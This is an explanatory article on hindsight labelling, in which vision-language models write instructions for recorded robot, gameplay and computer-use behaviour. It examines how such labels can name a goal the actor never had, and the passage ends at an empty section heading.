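# Vision-language models as labellers of recorded behaviour, and the problem of wrongly inferred intent

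## Recorded behaviour and the missing instruction

Hindsight labelling means writing an instruction for behaviour after it has happened. Researchers use it to prepare training data for robots, for agents that play video games and for programs that operate a computer through its screen. These systems learn to follow instructions from recordings paired with written instructions, and recordings are much easier to get than the instructions. In early projects, people watched the recordings and wrote the instructions. Later projects used a vision-language model (VLM) instead, a neural network that takes in images or video together with text and produces text, or a score for how well a text and an image match.

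A recording shows a person picking up the leftmost of three cans on a table and dropping it in a bin. A labeller, human or VLM, could write "throw away a can" or "remove the left can". "Clear the table" is also possible, if the person meant to deal with the other two cans next but the recording ended first. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, use a similar scene to argue that one demonstration can illustrate several behaviours and is therefore worth several labels. But the person may have had only one of these goals in mind, and the video would look the same whichever it was.

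### Trajectories, policies and the training objective

A trajectory is a recording of one episode, made up of a sequence of observations, usually video frames, and the actions that went with them. The actor is the person or machine whose behaviour is recorded. If the person at the table moved a robot arm by remote control (teleoperation), the trajectory contains camera images and the motor commands sent to the arm. If the person used bare hands, it contains only images, and a robot can learn from it only after a further step turns the visible motion into robot actions.

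A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the current observation. In most current work it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A language-conditioned policy also takes an instruction as input. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, l)$, the probability of action $a$ given the robot's sensor readings $s$ and a free-form sentence $l$. Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters.

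Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the actor took there, and $\ell$ for the sentence that accompanies trajectory $\tau$ in a dataset $D$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(\tau,\ell)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell).$$

If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3; at 0.9 it is about −0.1. Training therefore adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable. The instruction $\ell$ is only an input, and the formula does not test whether it is true of the recording or whether the actor had it in mind. If the can recording is labelled "clear the table", training raises the probability of reaching for the leftmost can whenever the policy receives those words in a similar scene. If the end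 of an episode counts as an action, training also raises the probability of stopping after one can.

Most robot policies of this kind now start as a VLM. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes VLMs such as CLIP as models that place pictures and texts in a common space, which helps a robot find the object mentioned in a command. Linking words to the things, motions and relations in a scene is called grounding. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that engineers have fine-tuned to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term VLA to RT-2, a system that wrote robot actions as text tokens so that the language model could produce them like words. In the survey's general formula, unlike the one above, the policy predicts a chunk of several future actions at once and also takes in the robot's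 own joint and gripper readings.

The log-probability objective is the textbook version. *Explicit Kinematic Guidance from Analytic Concepts for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) allows either that loss or the squared error between predicted and demonstrated actions, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a continuous action. The choice of loss affects how smoothly the robot moves but not the labelling problem, because in each version the recorded action is the target and the sentence is an input that training does not check.

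### Why recordings lack text

A trajectory can have an instruction from the start because someone gave the actor one. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the usual VLA training data as observations, actions, and a high-level instruction that specifies the goal. An instruction that the actor received before acting is a command. For instance, the teleoperators in the work of Xiao and colleagues worked from a list of 551 commands.

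Collecting data this way is slow, because someone has to invent the tasks, reset the scene and cut the recording at the right places. Play data avoids these steps. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) let operators control a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons, doing whatever they were curious about. In the same collection time, play covered 4.2 times more of the space of possible interactions than expert demonstrations of 18 set tasks. But the log contains only observations and actions.

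Whether such a log is missing an instruction depends on whether the operator had a goal during play. Lynch and colleagues insist that play is deliberate. In their account, the operator sees a ball next to a cup, pictures the ball in the cup, picks one of several ways to get it there (placing, tossing, bouncing) and carries it out. The operator therefore had a goal that nobody wrote down. *PlayPolicy* (2026), which trains a dexterous robot hand from play, calls the same sort of data "goal-free". The two descriptions are compatible if "goal-free" means only that no experimenter assigned a goal. If the term is taken literally, a labeller would have no intent to recover, and the best available label would be a statement of what happened.

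Other recordings lack commands for more ordinary reasons. A player records a game to share it or review it later. A screen recording shows the clicks of someone who already knew what they wanted and had no reason to type it, and a navigation log may give a robot's route but not the reason for the trip. Kadam and Parsa trace the same shift away from purpose-made demonstrations in robotics. One recent model, GR00T N1.7, draws on 20,000 hours of first-person video, and the navigation system LeLaN learns from YouTube tours. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), even robot demonstrations rarely spell out some kinds of knowledge, including human intentions.

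### Asking people afterwards

The obvious remedy is to show the recording to a person and ask them to write the instruction. Lynch and Sermanet did this with the play data from the simulated desk. Untrained annotators saw a looping clip of one to two seconds, along with its first and last frames, and answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" in any words they liked. Their answers include "open the drawer", "slightly close your hand" and, for one clip, "do nothing." The guidelines asked them to describe only the main actions and to think of an instruction that would lead another person to produce a similar video.

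Sentences of this kind are hindsight labels, which are instructions that someone writes after the event and attaches to the trajectory as if they had been the command. In the stored dataset, hindsight labels and commands are indistinguishable, since both are lines of text beside a recording. But unlike a command, which comes first and helps to bring the behaviour about, a hindsight label has no influence on it. An annotator who answers the question "How do I go from start to finish?" has not established what the operator wanted. Lynch and Sermanet's pseudocode calls for an instruction that makes the trajectory optimal, so the annotator's task is to find a goal for which the behaviour would have been the right thing to do.

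The method worked. A policy trained on many clips with goal images and a few with sentences succeeded on 68.6% of single tasks when given typed instructions. An earlier policy given a picture of the desired end state succeeded on 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error. However, the clips were easy to label because in two seconds an arm can pull a drawer or press a button, which leaves little room for a purpose beyond the visible movement. The researchers also obtained the test instructions by showing annotators videos of completed tasks, so the test could show whether the policy understood annotators' descriptions, but not whether those descriptions matched what the operators had been trying to do during play. The can recording is longer, which leaves more room for a description to differ from the operator's intent.

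The cost of human labelling limits the approach. About seven hours of play yielded some 10 million windows, and people labelled 10,000 of them, or roughly 0.1%. That percentage overstates the saving because the windows overlap heavily, and 10,000 clips of one to two seconds add up to between three and six hours of footage. Xiao and colleagues had people label 2,800 of 80,000 real-robot episodes and used a VLM to label the rest, citing the time and expense of human work.

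### From reached states to sentences

The idea of giving a recording a new goal after the fact is older than its use with language. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the reward comes only with full success, an agent that never succeeds learns nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the solution with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The shot still demonstrates how to hit a net placed further to the right.

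Their algorithm stores each episode with the goal the agent was pursuing, then stores it again with a goal the agent actually reached. Every goal $g$ has a test $f_g(s)$ that returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The method assumes a known function $m$ that maps each state to a goal it satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. In the robot experiments, a goal is a target position for a box or a puck, and $m$ returns the position where the object ended up.

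A toy problem shows how much replayed goals can help. The agent flips one bit at a time in a string of $n$ bits, trying to match a target string, and receives the same penalty for every step that doesn't reach the target. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solved the problem only up to 13 bits without replayed goals, but up to 50 bits with them.

Replacing the goal is legitimate here because, as Andrychowicz and colleagues note, the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. The puck would have travelled the same path whatever the player had wanted. The new label is also true by construction, since $m$ returns only goals that the state satisfies. The original goal is still recorded, so nobody has to guess it.

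Lynch and colleagues applied the technique to behaviour cloning by cutting a random window out of the play log and treating its last frame as the goal. The final state is known to be reachable from the first because the robot reached it in the recording.

When the goal is a sentence, the function $m$ is no longer available. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, point out that there is no obvious mapping from camera images to an instruction in language, and that language can express goals such as "fetch a ball that is not blue", which no single position captures. Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, add that in a continuous physical world infinitely many states satisfy the same instruction.

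Both groups found substitutes for $m$ in small artificial worlds. Röder and colleagues used a hand-written program in the simulator to supply the new sentence. If a robot was told to "reach the green cube" but touched the blue one, the program supplied the label "reach the blue cube". They also trained a network on successful episodes to produce such sentences. Cideron and colleagues had done the same in a grid world, where their network's accuracy rose to 78%. These solutions depended on a closed set of instructions. Even the richest setting used by Röder and colleagues had only 81, all about reaching one of two objects.

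In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to relabel a robot's failed attempts. They note that earlier methods could observe the outcome and use it as the goal, whereas the instruction that a vision-language-action (VLA) model's attempt satisfied has to be inferred from the behaviour. They also warn that a VLM asked to describe an attempt will usually produce some instruction, even when the robot only moved by accident.

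In the example of the three cans, the older method would correctly record that a can is now in the bin. The final frame fits both "throw away a can" and "remove the left can", and the method cannot choose between them. The frame does not fit "clear the table", since two cans remain, so a labeller that accepts only goals the final state satisfies will never produce that label, even if those were the exact words the person heard. A labeller that accepts unfinished goals has to predict what would have happened after the recording ended.

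The person's intent is the goal they were pursuing, whether or not they reached it. A wrong-intent label fits the visible record but names a goal the actor did not have. Such a label need not spoil the training example. If the person took the leftmost can only because it was nearest, the recording is still a sound demonstration of how to remove the left can, just as the missed shot was a sound demonstration for a net in another place. But if the person wanted only one can gone, the label "Clear the table" would present a recording of one can going into the bin as an example of clearing a table. Some wrong-intent labels are therefore still useful for training the robot, while others teach it the wrong task, and the video alone may not be enough to tell them apart. When can a sentence that fits the video safely replace the instruction the actor was following?

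## How a model writes the instruction afterwards

A labeller can rule out a goal only if something in its input conflicts with that goal. In the recording of the three cans, the first and last frames show that two cans remain, but only the full video shows whether the person first reached for the middle can and let go of it. If the input also includes the command, the labeller already knows the goal and only needs to reword it. Labelling procedures for robot data differ mainly in what the model receives, and in whether it picks a sentence or writes one.

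### Choosing from a list

DIAL (data-driven instruction augmentation for language-conditioned control), which Xiao and colleagues published in 2022, uses a labeller that cannot write its own sentences, so it scores every sentence on a fixed list against a recording and attaches the best matches. The recordings show a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen, controlled by teleoperators who discarded failed attempts. Crowd workers labelled 2,800 episodes by looking at the first and last frames and writing how they would tell a robot to get from one to the other. Each of these episodes received two such sentences, which made 5,600 examples.

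The researchers used these examples to adapt CLIP to the kitchen. CLIP has an image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors. A small extra network $f$ merges the vectors of the first frame $o_1$ and the last frame $o_T$ into a single vector for the trajectory $\tau$. All vectors are scaled to length one, and the match between a sentence $\ell$ and the trajectory is their cosine similarity:

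$$z_\tau=\frac{f([I(o_1);I(o_T)])}{\lVert f([I(o_1);I(o_T)])\rVert},\qquad z_\ell=\frac{T(\ell)}{\lVert T(\ell)\rVert},\qquad d(\ell,\tau)=z_\ell\cdot z_\tau .$$

Fine-tuning took 64 examples at a time, compared every episode with every sentence and adjusted the networks so that each episode scored highest with its own sentence. If two of the 64 episodes show a can going into a bowl, this training treats each episode's sentence as wrong for the other, even if both sentences are true of both episodes. Even so, the fine-tuned CLIP labelled the kitchen episodes much more accurately than the original model or a copy trained only on the kitchen data.

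The list $L$ held 18,719 candidate sentences, some from the crowd workers and the rest from GPT-3, a language model without access to the images. Xiao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for imaginative variations on the teleoperators' commands, so "pick up the orange" might become "retrieve the orange from the sink" even if there was no sink. They allowed this because they expected CLIP to filter out sentences that did not fit. CLIP selected 3,675 different sentences, and 86.3% of its selections came from the crowd workers.

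A softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to one:

$$P(\ell\mid o_1,o_T)=\frac{\exp\big(d(\ell,\tau)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{\ell'\in L}\exp\big(d(\ell',\tau)/\alpha\big)} .$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares favour the best match. Top-k selection attaches the $k$ highest-ranked sentences to every episode. Min-p selection attaches every sentence with a share of at least $p$, so an episode gets at most $1/p$ sentences and sometimes none.

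Suppose the list for the can recording had only three sentences, with similarities of 0.80 for "throw away a can", 0.78 for "remove the left can" and 0.60 for "clear the table". With $\alpha = 0.05$, their shares are 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. Top-1 selection would keep only the first sentence, and a min-p threshold of 0.2 would keep the first two. Adding "take away the can on the left", also at 0.78, would lower the share of "throw away a can" to 0.42, although the recording has not changed. The share measures how well a sentence matches the recording relative to the rest of the list, not the probability that the sentence is true, let alone that it was the person's goal.

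In one of the real episodes, the teleoperator's command was to place a green can in a white bowl. CLIP's first choice added that the bowl was on the left side of the table. The second, with a share of 0.14, called the bowl a cup, and the third, with 0.12, wrongly described the can as close to a water bottle. The eighth mentioned picking up the can but left out the bowl. A threshold of 0.2 would keep only the first choice, whereas top-3 selection would also put the false third sentence into the training data.

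To see how strict the selection should be, Xiao and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of six sets of labels, adding the commands and the crowd workers' sentences each time. They tested each policy in 80 trials on instructions new to it. Human raters estimated how accurate the labels were from a sample of 50 episodes.

| Selection | CLIP labels | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
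|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Top 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Top 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Top 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Share of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Share of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Share of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Adding more labels did not help once their accuracy fell. With ten labels per episode, the policy did worse than with no CLIP labels. The most accurate set did not produce the best policy either, but it fell short by 3.7 points, or three trials out of 80, which could easily be chance. Even the ten-point gap between the 0.2 threshold and top-1 selection is only eight trials. The 25-point gap between the 0.2 threshold and top-10 selection is too large to attribute to chance.

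The labels also had to come from a model with access to the images. When GPT-3 reworded the instructions without that access, success fell from 42.5% to 30.0%. Another comparison is closer to play data because it leaves the teleoperators' commands out of training. A policy trained only on the crowd workers' sentences succeeded in 27.5% of trials, and one that also had CLIP's labels succeeded in 47.5%. But the teleoperators were still following commands when the behaviour was recorded, and failed episodes had been removed. A true description of such an episode is more likely to match the operator's intent than a true description of unscripted play.

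The raters judged whether a label accurately described the episode, not whether it matched the command. The labeller is also given only two frames, which don't show what happened in between. If an arm lifts a can and puts it back, the two images are the same as if the arm had never moved. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their labeller has no access to how the robot did a task.

### Writing about one image

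A fixed list contains only the sentences someone thought to include. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) replaced the list with Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter VLM that writes free text. They recorded a simulated agent in a computer-rendered house. They had trained the agent on human behaviour, leaving out every episode that mentioned the words they planned to teach, so it could lift things but did not know what "plane" meant.

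The researchers put the agent in a room with ten objects, told it "Lift an object" and recorded about 10,000 episodes. They discarded the roughly 3% in which it lifted nothing. They then gave Flamingo the final image of each remaining episode with the question "What is this object?" and used a script to put "Lift a" in front of the answer. Finally, they retrained the agent by behaviour cloning on the last five seconds of each episode, with the new sentence as the instruction.

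When told to lift a particular object, the original agent succeeded 7.1% of the time, about what random choice would give. After retraining on Flamingo's labels, it succeeded 64.4% of the time. With labels taken directly from the simulator, it succeeded 97.9% of the time, so the recordings contained enough information and Flamingo's labels were what limited performance. Only 54.7% of Flamingo's answers contained the name that the test instructions used for the object.

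The researchers could get different labels for the same recording by changing the question. They tried this with five objects in five colours, asking first for the object and then for its colour. One agent learned the object names from these recordings (83.0% success) and another learned the colours (80.6%). Asking whether the object was food or a toy worked less well at first, and the agent reached only 60.8% on a task with two possible answers, because Flamingo tended to label the rendered food as a toy, or both food and a toy. Success rose to 82.8% when the prompt included example images of two foods and two toys.

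The last experiment taught the preferences of an invented person, John Doe, which can't be seen in an image. The prompt stated what he liked and gave examples, and Flamingo judged whether he would like the object in each final image. Success was 76.7% when he liked all the food and none of the toys, and 64.2% when he liked some items from each group.

The agent's command was "Lift an object" throughout. It was never trying to lift a banana, something yellow or something John Doe likes, so these labels would all be wrong as statements of intent. They are better read as outcome labels, which describe what the actor achieved, not what it was trying to do. Like the missed hockey shot, the episodes are still sound demonstrations of what the labels describe. The recording supported both "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow", and the researchers' question determined which label was used.

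Giving Flamingo example images of all ten objects raised the accuracy of its labels from 54.7% to 77.2%, but unexpectedly lowered the retrained agent's success from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong labels mostly used none of the ten objects' names. It might write "ping pong paddle" where the test instructions used "racket", which did little harm because the phrase never appeared in the test. With examples, Flamingo guessed one of the ten names when it was uncertain, and a wrong guess trained the agent to associate a name used in the test with the wrong object.

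Sumers and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures. Accuracy is the share of all trajectories that are labelled correctly, while precision is the share of correct labels among those that name one of the ten objects. In a regression of task success across ten objects and four sets of labels, the coefficient was 1.44 for precision and 0.16 for accuracy. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident raised success from 52.9% to 78.6% for the guided version, but only from 64.4% to 66.1% for the unguided one. As in the kitchen experiments, leaving doubtful recordings unlabelled was better than labelling them all. The finding that irrelevant labels do no harm is less likely to carry over, because it depended on a test with ten known words. A household robot that has to follow any sentence could be asked to fetch an object named in those labels, such as a ping pong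 paddle.

A single final image cannot show movement or the order of events. Flamingo only had to identify the lifted object, however, because the script supplied the verb and the researchers had already removed the episodes without a lift. In the guided version, it often named something in the background when the lifted object was hard to recognise.

### Cutting a long recording into tasks

A long play session contains many tasks, so a labeller has to find where each one starts and ends as well as describe it. *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (Blank and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called NILS that does both. It works from ordinary colour video and combines existing models without training any of them on robot data.

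NILS starts by having Gemini, a VLM from Google, name every object in eight evenly spaced frames. Gemini may give the same object several names, so a separate detector draws a box around whatever each name refers to. NILS then treats names whose boxes largely overlap as one object. In a test with 185 objects, this procedure found 94% of them, compared with 70% from a single frame. A language model then identifies which objects can move, which are containers and which can be open or closed.

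Other models track these objects and the gripper through the video. They estimate depth, detect movement and compare each drawer or door with descriptions of its possible states. NILS turns every change into a stock sentence with a timestamp, such as "Drawer changed from open to closed."

The same changes determine where one task ends and the next begins. Each kind of evidence $k$, for instance an object that moved or a gripper that opened, contributes a confidence $S_k(b)$ for a possible boundary $b$. NILS accepts the boundary if the weighted sum

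$$S(b)=\sum_k w_k\,S_k(b)$$

exceeds a threshold. The weights $w_k$ are equal. A higher threshold makes the boundaries and the labels more reliable, at the price of missing more of the tasks. A language model then receives the stock sentences for the stretch between two boundaries and writes an instruction.

This last model never receives the video, so the label can include a fact that the trackers miss only as a guess. Blank and colleagues report trouble with granular material and with objects that look alike. Three identical cans would be hard, because the system has to keep track of which can moved to produce "remove the left can" correctly.

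NILS can also describe a longer stretch of a recording by giving the language model the observations from several tasks at once. In one recording, the robot moved a pan on a kitchen towel, put a chicken wing to the left of the pan and moved a spoon to a corner of the stove top. The language model summed this up as "Prepare the stove top for cooking the chicken wing." The label fits the visible events, but none of the tracked changes involves cooking. The model added that purpose from general knowledge about kitchens. Another summary, "Put the toys in the washing machine", is much closer to what the robot did.

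In the main accuracy test, human evaluators watched clips from 14 long recordings and judged whether the labels were correct. NILS scored 84% when the researchers supplied the correct boundaries and 66% when it had to find them itself. GPT-4o scored 51% and Gemini 1.5 scored 16%, both with the correct boundaries. The two VLMs often named the right object but got the course of events wrong. These results for 2024 models explain why a system at that time needed so many parts, but they don't measure the VLMs that label robot data in 2026.

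NILS's clearest advantage over crowdsourced labels is cost. Labelling 31,000 trajectories from BridgeV2, a large public dataset of robot manipulation, cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5,000 for human labels. The human labels are also imperfect, and one of them is a link to a YouTube video.

The results do not clearly show which labels train the better policy. Blank and colleagues trained the same robot policy, Octo, separately on the NILS labels and the crowdsourced labels, then tested each version on a real arm, with 15 attempts at each of two tasks. The NILS policy succeeded in 63% of attempts and the crowdsourced policy in 60%, a difference of one attempt in 30. Both almost always failed in simulation, where full success on three tasks modelled on BridgeV2 averaged 2.8% with NILS labels and 4.2% with crowdsourced ones. The NILS policy grasped the correct object somewhat more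 often in two of these tasks, but in the third, which involved a carrot, it did so in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 40.3% for the crowdsourced policy. The results suggest that automatic labels can be about as useful as crowdsourced ones for simple pick-and-place tasks, but they don't support many conclusions beyond that.

In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues use a single VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the chain of specialised models. Their method, TREAD, also starts from recordings that already have a command. The VLM first generates a plan of sub-tasks from the command and the opening frame. It then uses the plan and the video to identify when each sub-task begins and ends. For each resulting clip, it uses the first frame and the sub-task label to generate alternative wordings that mention colours, shapes or positions.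 Asking for the segmentation in a single step gave poor results.

The plan helps the VLM find the boundaries, but it also makes the VLM propose labels before it has any evidence of what the operator did. Suppose the command for the can recording was "clear the table". From the opening frame, the VLM would plan for three cans, and the video step would have to drop the plans for the two that stayed. An error in the plan can remain after the video step, as it does in an example that the researchers put in the published prompt to show the VLM how to do the job. The command is to put a white mug on the left plate, but the planned sub-tasks move it to the right plate, and so does the sample answer, which was supposedly written after watching the video.

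Kuramshin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 570 demonstrations, fine-tuning two existing policies, Octo and the VLM-based π0-FAST, with and without the new labels. On single-goal tasks with reworded commands, the labels raised success from 82% to 91% for Octo and from 47% to 67% for π0-FAST. On familiar commands in scenes that were new for them, success rose from 7% to 22% for Octo and from 28% to 34% for π0-FAST. Many of these figures have standard errors of 10 to 20 points. The alternative wordings did not consistently help, since π0-FAST reached 77% on the reworded commands with the sub-task labels alone. On two-goal tasks with an unfamiliar combination of command and scene, policies with the new labels reached one goal more often but never both. The results are moderate evidence that splitting demonstrations helps with short tasks, but they don't show that it helps a robot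 finish longer ones.

### What current pipelines do

Most robot training pipelines described in 2025 and 2026 have one general-purpose VLM write the text directly, as Sumers and colleagues did, but use video clips or several frames instead of one image. Some also give the VLM an existing instruction.

Rewording is the more cautious use. *InstructVLA* (2025) gives GPT-4o three frames of each episode and the original instruction, and has it write paraphrases, scene descriptions, and questions with answers. The paper calls the true instruction crucial for accuracy, because even the best VLMs made errors about robot scenes. *Actions as Language* (2025) gives its labeller more information than any other pipeline here. Gemini 2.5 receives the instruction, the whole trajectory with the recorded actions, and an explanation of the robot's coordinates, such as that a positive x value means forward.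 It then divides the trajectory into steps and describes them, and does not have to judge from the images whether the arm moved left or the gripper closed.

*MolmoAct2* (2026) rewords the instructions in several public robot datasets. One reason is that instructions are often repeated, with only 104 different ones for 39,350 episodes in one dataset. Another is that volunteers who share recordings often leave placeholders such as "lerobot_test" instead of instructions. The open VLM Qwen3.5-27B receives a sample of frames and the original text, and writes a new instruction with a randomly chosen target length. This raised the number of different labels from 71,121 to 146,485.

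That count measures variety, not accuracy. When the original text is "pick up the cup", the VLM paraphrases a person's description of the task, but when it is "lerobot_test", the VLM has to infer the task from the frames, which is as uncertain as labelling play data. Both results enter the dataset as ordinary instructions. A long target length also adds risk, because expanding a four-word command to 15 words requires details that only the frames can supply.

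Other pipelines add text that goes beyond the original task. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) has a VLM annotate demonstrations separately for physical motion, scene composition, arm pose, and reasoning. In *CAST* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes instructions that the robot could have followed instead of the one it did. *Qwen-VLA* mixes the datasets' original annotations with model-written captions and discards trajectories whose text does not match the visible motion. Such a filter can catch "open the drawer" on a video of a closing drawer, but not a label that infers the wrong intent, because that label still matches the motion.

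Some developers have the VLM write the instruction from the recording itself. According to Figure's *Helix* (2025), which describes a model for humanoid robots, the company collected about 500 hours of teleoperation and had a VLM label clips from the robots' own cameras. Figure asked the VLM what instruction one would have given the robot to get the action in the video. Lynch and Sermanet asked their human annotators nearly the same question, which assumes that the clip shows someone carrying out an instruction. It encourages the VLM to name a task even if the operator was only moving the arm out of the way, which is the problem Xu and colleagues warn about. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) cuts its videos into clips of one basic action each and has Qwen3-VL, another large VLM, write instructions for the whole task and for the individual steps.

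The largest of these efforts, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), puts off working out what the instruction was. It uses more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing everyday tasks with handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's hand and record their own movements. Manually marking where each task began and ended would have been too much work, so the developers cut the recordings into clips of equal length. Qwen3.5-27B then described how the grippers and objects changed within each clip. It processed the whole collection in about two weeks, or roughly 300 hours of recording per hour.

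Clips of equal length can begin in the middle of a reach and end with an object in the air, so many of them contain no complete task to name. A label that describes the change avoids this problem. One clip of the can recording might get the label "the gripper lifts the leftmost can off the table and carries it towards the bin", which is true whichever of the three goals the person had. The model trained on such labels learns to bring about a described change. In experiments on about 20,000 hours of this data, its errors in predicting actions on held-out recordings fell as the training data grew. That does not show that the labels are right, because if the VLM regularly mistook one kind of object for another, the mistake would appear in both the training and the held-out labels, and the model could score well by learning it.

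People give robots commands rather than descriptions of state changes, so *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses a second stage of training with about 10,000 hours of data labelled with ordinary commands. This includes more than 7,200 hours of robot recordings for which people chose the clip boundaries and Qwen3.5 wrote the instructions, and over 1,000 hours for which people chose the boundaries and wrote the instructions themselves. Whoever chooses the boundaries decides which actions belong together, and so makes part of the judgement about the task before the VLM writes the instruction. If a clip ends when the first of three cans drops into the bin, "clear the table" is no longer a plausible label, and if it runs until all three are gone, "throw away a can" is too narrow.

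## Labelling human gameplay and computer use

People at a keyboard often pursue several goals at once. A player who fells a tree in Valheim, a survival game, may want the wood, a wall to build from it and a shelter before nightfall, and a label naming any of these would correctly describe the player's intent. The teleoperators in the robot datasets mostly worked on one short command at a time, whereas a gaming session or a morning of office work can run for hours without a clear break between tasks. The labeller therefore also has to decide how much of the session one instruction should cover. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), a dataset and benchmark built from 21 big-budget games, aligns its footage with instructions for several time horizons.

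The screen also leaves out much of what would explain the behaviour. A player may be following a friend's advice on a voice call, and an office worker may be answering a question a colleague asked in the corridor. Goals that involve avoiding something are also hard to see. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) want their game agent to follow prompts such as "win using only an ax". Footage of a player winning with only an axe fits this prompt whether the player refused other weapons or never found any.

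A robot log contains the motor commands, but a gameplay video from the internet shows only the effects of the player's key presses. Yue and colleagues therefore trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than inferring intent, because the effect of a key press is far more predictable than a player's choice of key. They then trained a policy on a tenth of their labelled recordings, with and without extra videos that this model had labelled with actions. Adding the videos lowered the policy's perplexity on held-out recordings from 1.40 to 1.08, where 1 means perfect prediction. A VLM only helped to select the videos and cut out scenes without gameplay, and the researchers had planned but not yet added control by text.

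Collections of this kind have since grown. *NitroGen* (2026) covers 40,000 hours of action-labelled video from more than 1,000 games. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released more than 8,300 hours of human play with *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. Their company, Player2, describes the data as text-annotated in a post of the same title.

### Players who label their own sessions

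Google DeepMind's SIMA project trains agents to follow instructions in 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person would. For the first version, described in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected instructions in two main ways. In some sessions, participants played freely and instructions were added afterwards. In others, one participant told another what to do while both watched the same view of the game.

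The SIMA Team (2025) used both methods again in *SIMA 2*, which explains that players described their own actions after free play and tied each description to particular frames. A player is better placed to do this than a VLM because they may remember wanting the wood for a wall. But the SIMA Team cautions that these annotations "are not causally tied to the player's intent", since they are still hindsight labels. A player asked to describe their actions can also truthfully write "chop down the tree" without mentioning the wall.

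When a partner gives instructions live, a player who chops down a tree does so because the partner told them to. The method doesn't record why the partner wanted the tree down, so it establishes the player's immediate goal but not the plan behind it. It also takes two people to record one session.

The SIMA Team used heuristics and quality scores to remove poor data, and split most of the gameplay into spans that each pair one instruction with its frames and actions. Gemini models added further instructions and reasoning text. Abi Raad and colleagues had trained the first SIMA agent mainly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete, such as "chop down the tree". Short spans make labelling easier by leaving longer goals, such as "build a shelter", out of the training data.

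Gemini Pro also wrote thoughts and dialogue for a small set of good recordings. The SIMA Team wanted this text to be consistent with the visible scene and the player's actions, but it can be consistent with both and still describe thoughts the player never had. In training, SIMA 2 receives the instruction only as input but learns to produce the reasoning, so if Gemini invents a reason, the agent learns to give reasons of that kind. The same set of recordings includes stretches without any action, which teach the agent to stay still once it has finished a task.

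A later training stage, in which SIMA 2 learns by trial and error, uses human recordings but doesn't require knowing what the player intended. Programs search the recordings for moments when some goal is complete, and the researchers pair each moment with a nearby game state. For example, if an on-screen message shows that the player has collected wood, "collect wood" can become a practice task that starts shortly before the message appeared. Like the function $m$ in hindsight experience replay, the program only has to establish that the goal was met.

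SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as the first SIMA agent in the games it trained on, and comes close to human players. It also uses a different underlying model and training method, so the gain does not show how much any one kind of label contributed. Some tests would not reveal bad labels. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that in a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent may work out what to do without relying on the instruction.

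Another way to avoid guessing at intent is to generate the instruction and the behaviour together. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent builds game environments and tasks, and scripted experts with access to the game's internal state carry out the tasks. The system produced 150.3 hours of play in Minecraft and Roblox, with instructions, images, and keyboard and mouse actions. The instructions match what the scripts were doing, but the collection contains only goals that the system generated, which may differ from human players' goals.

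### Fixed questions about a racing game

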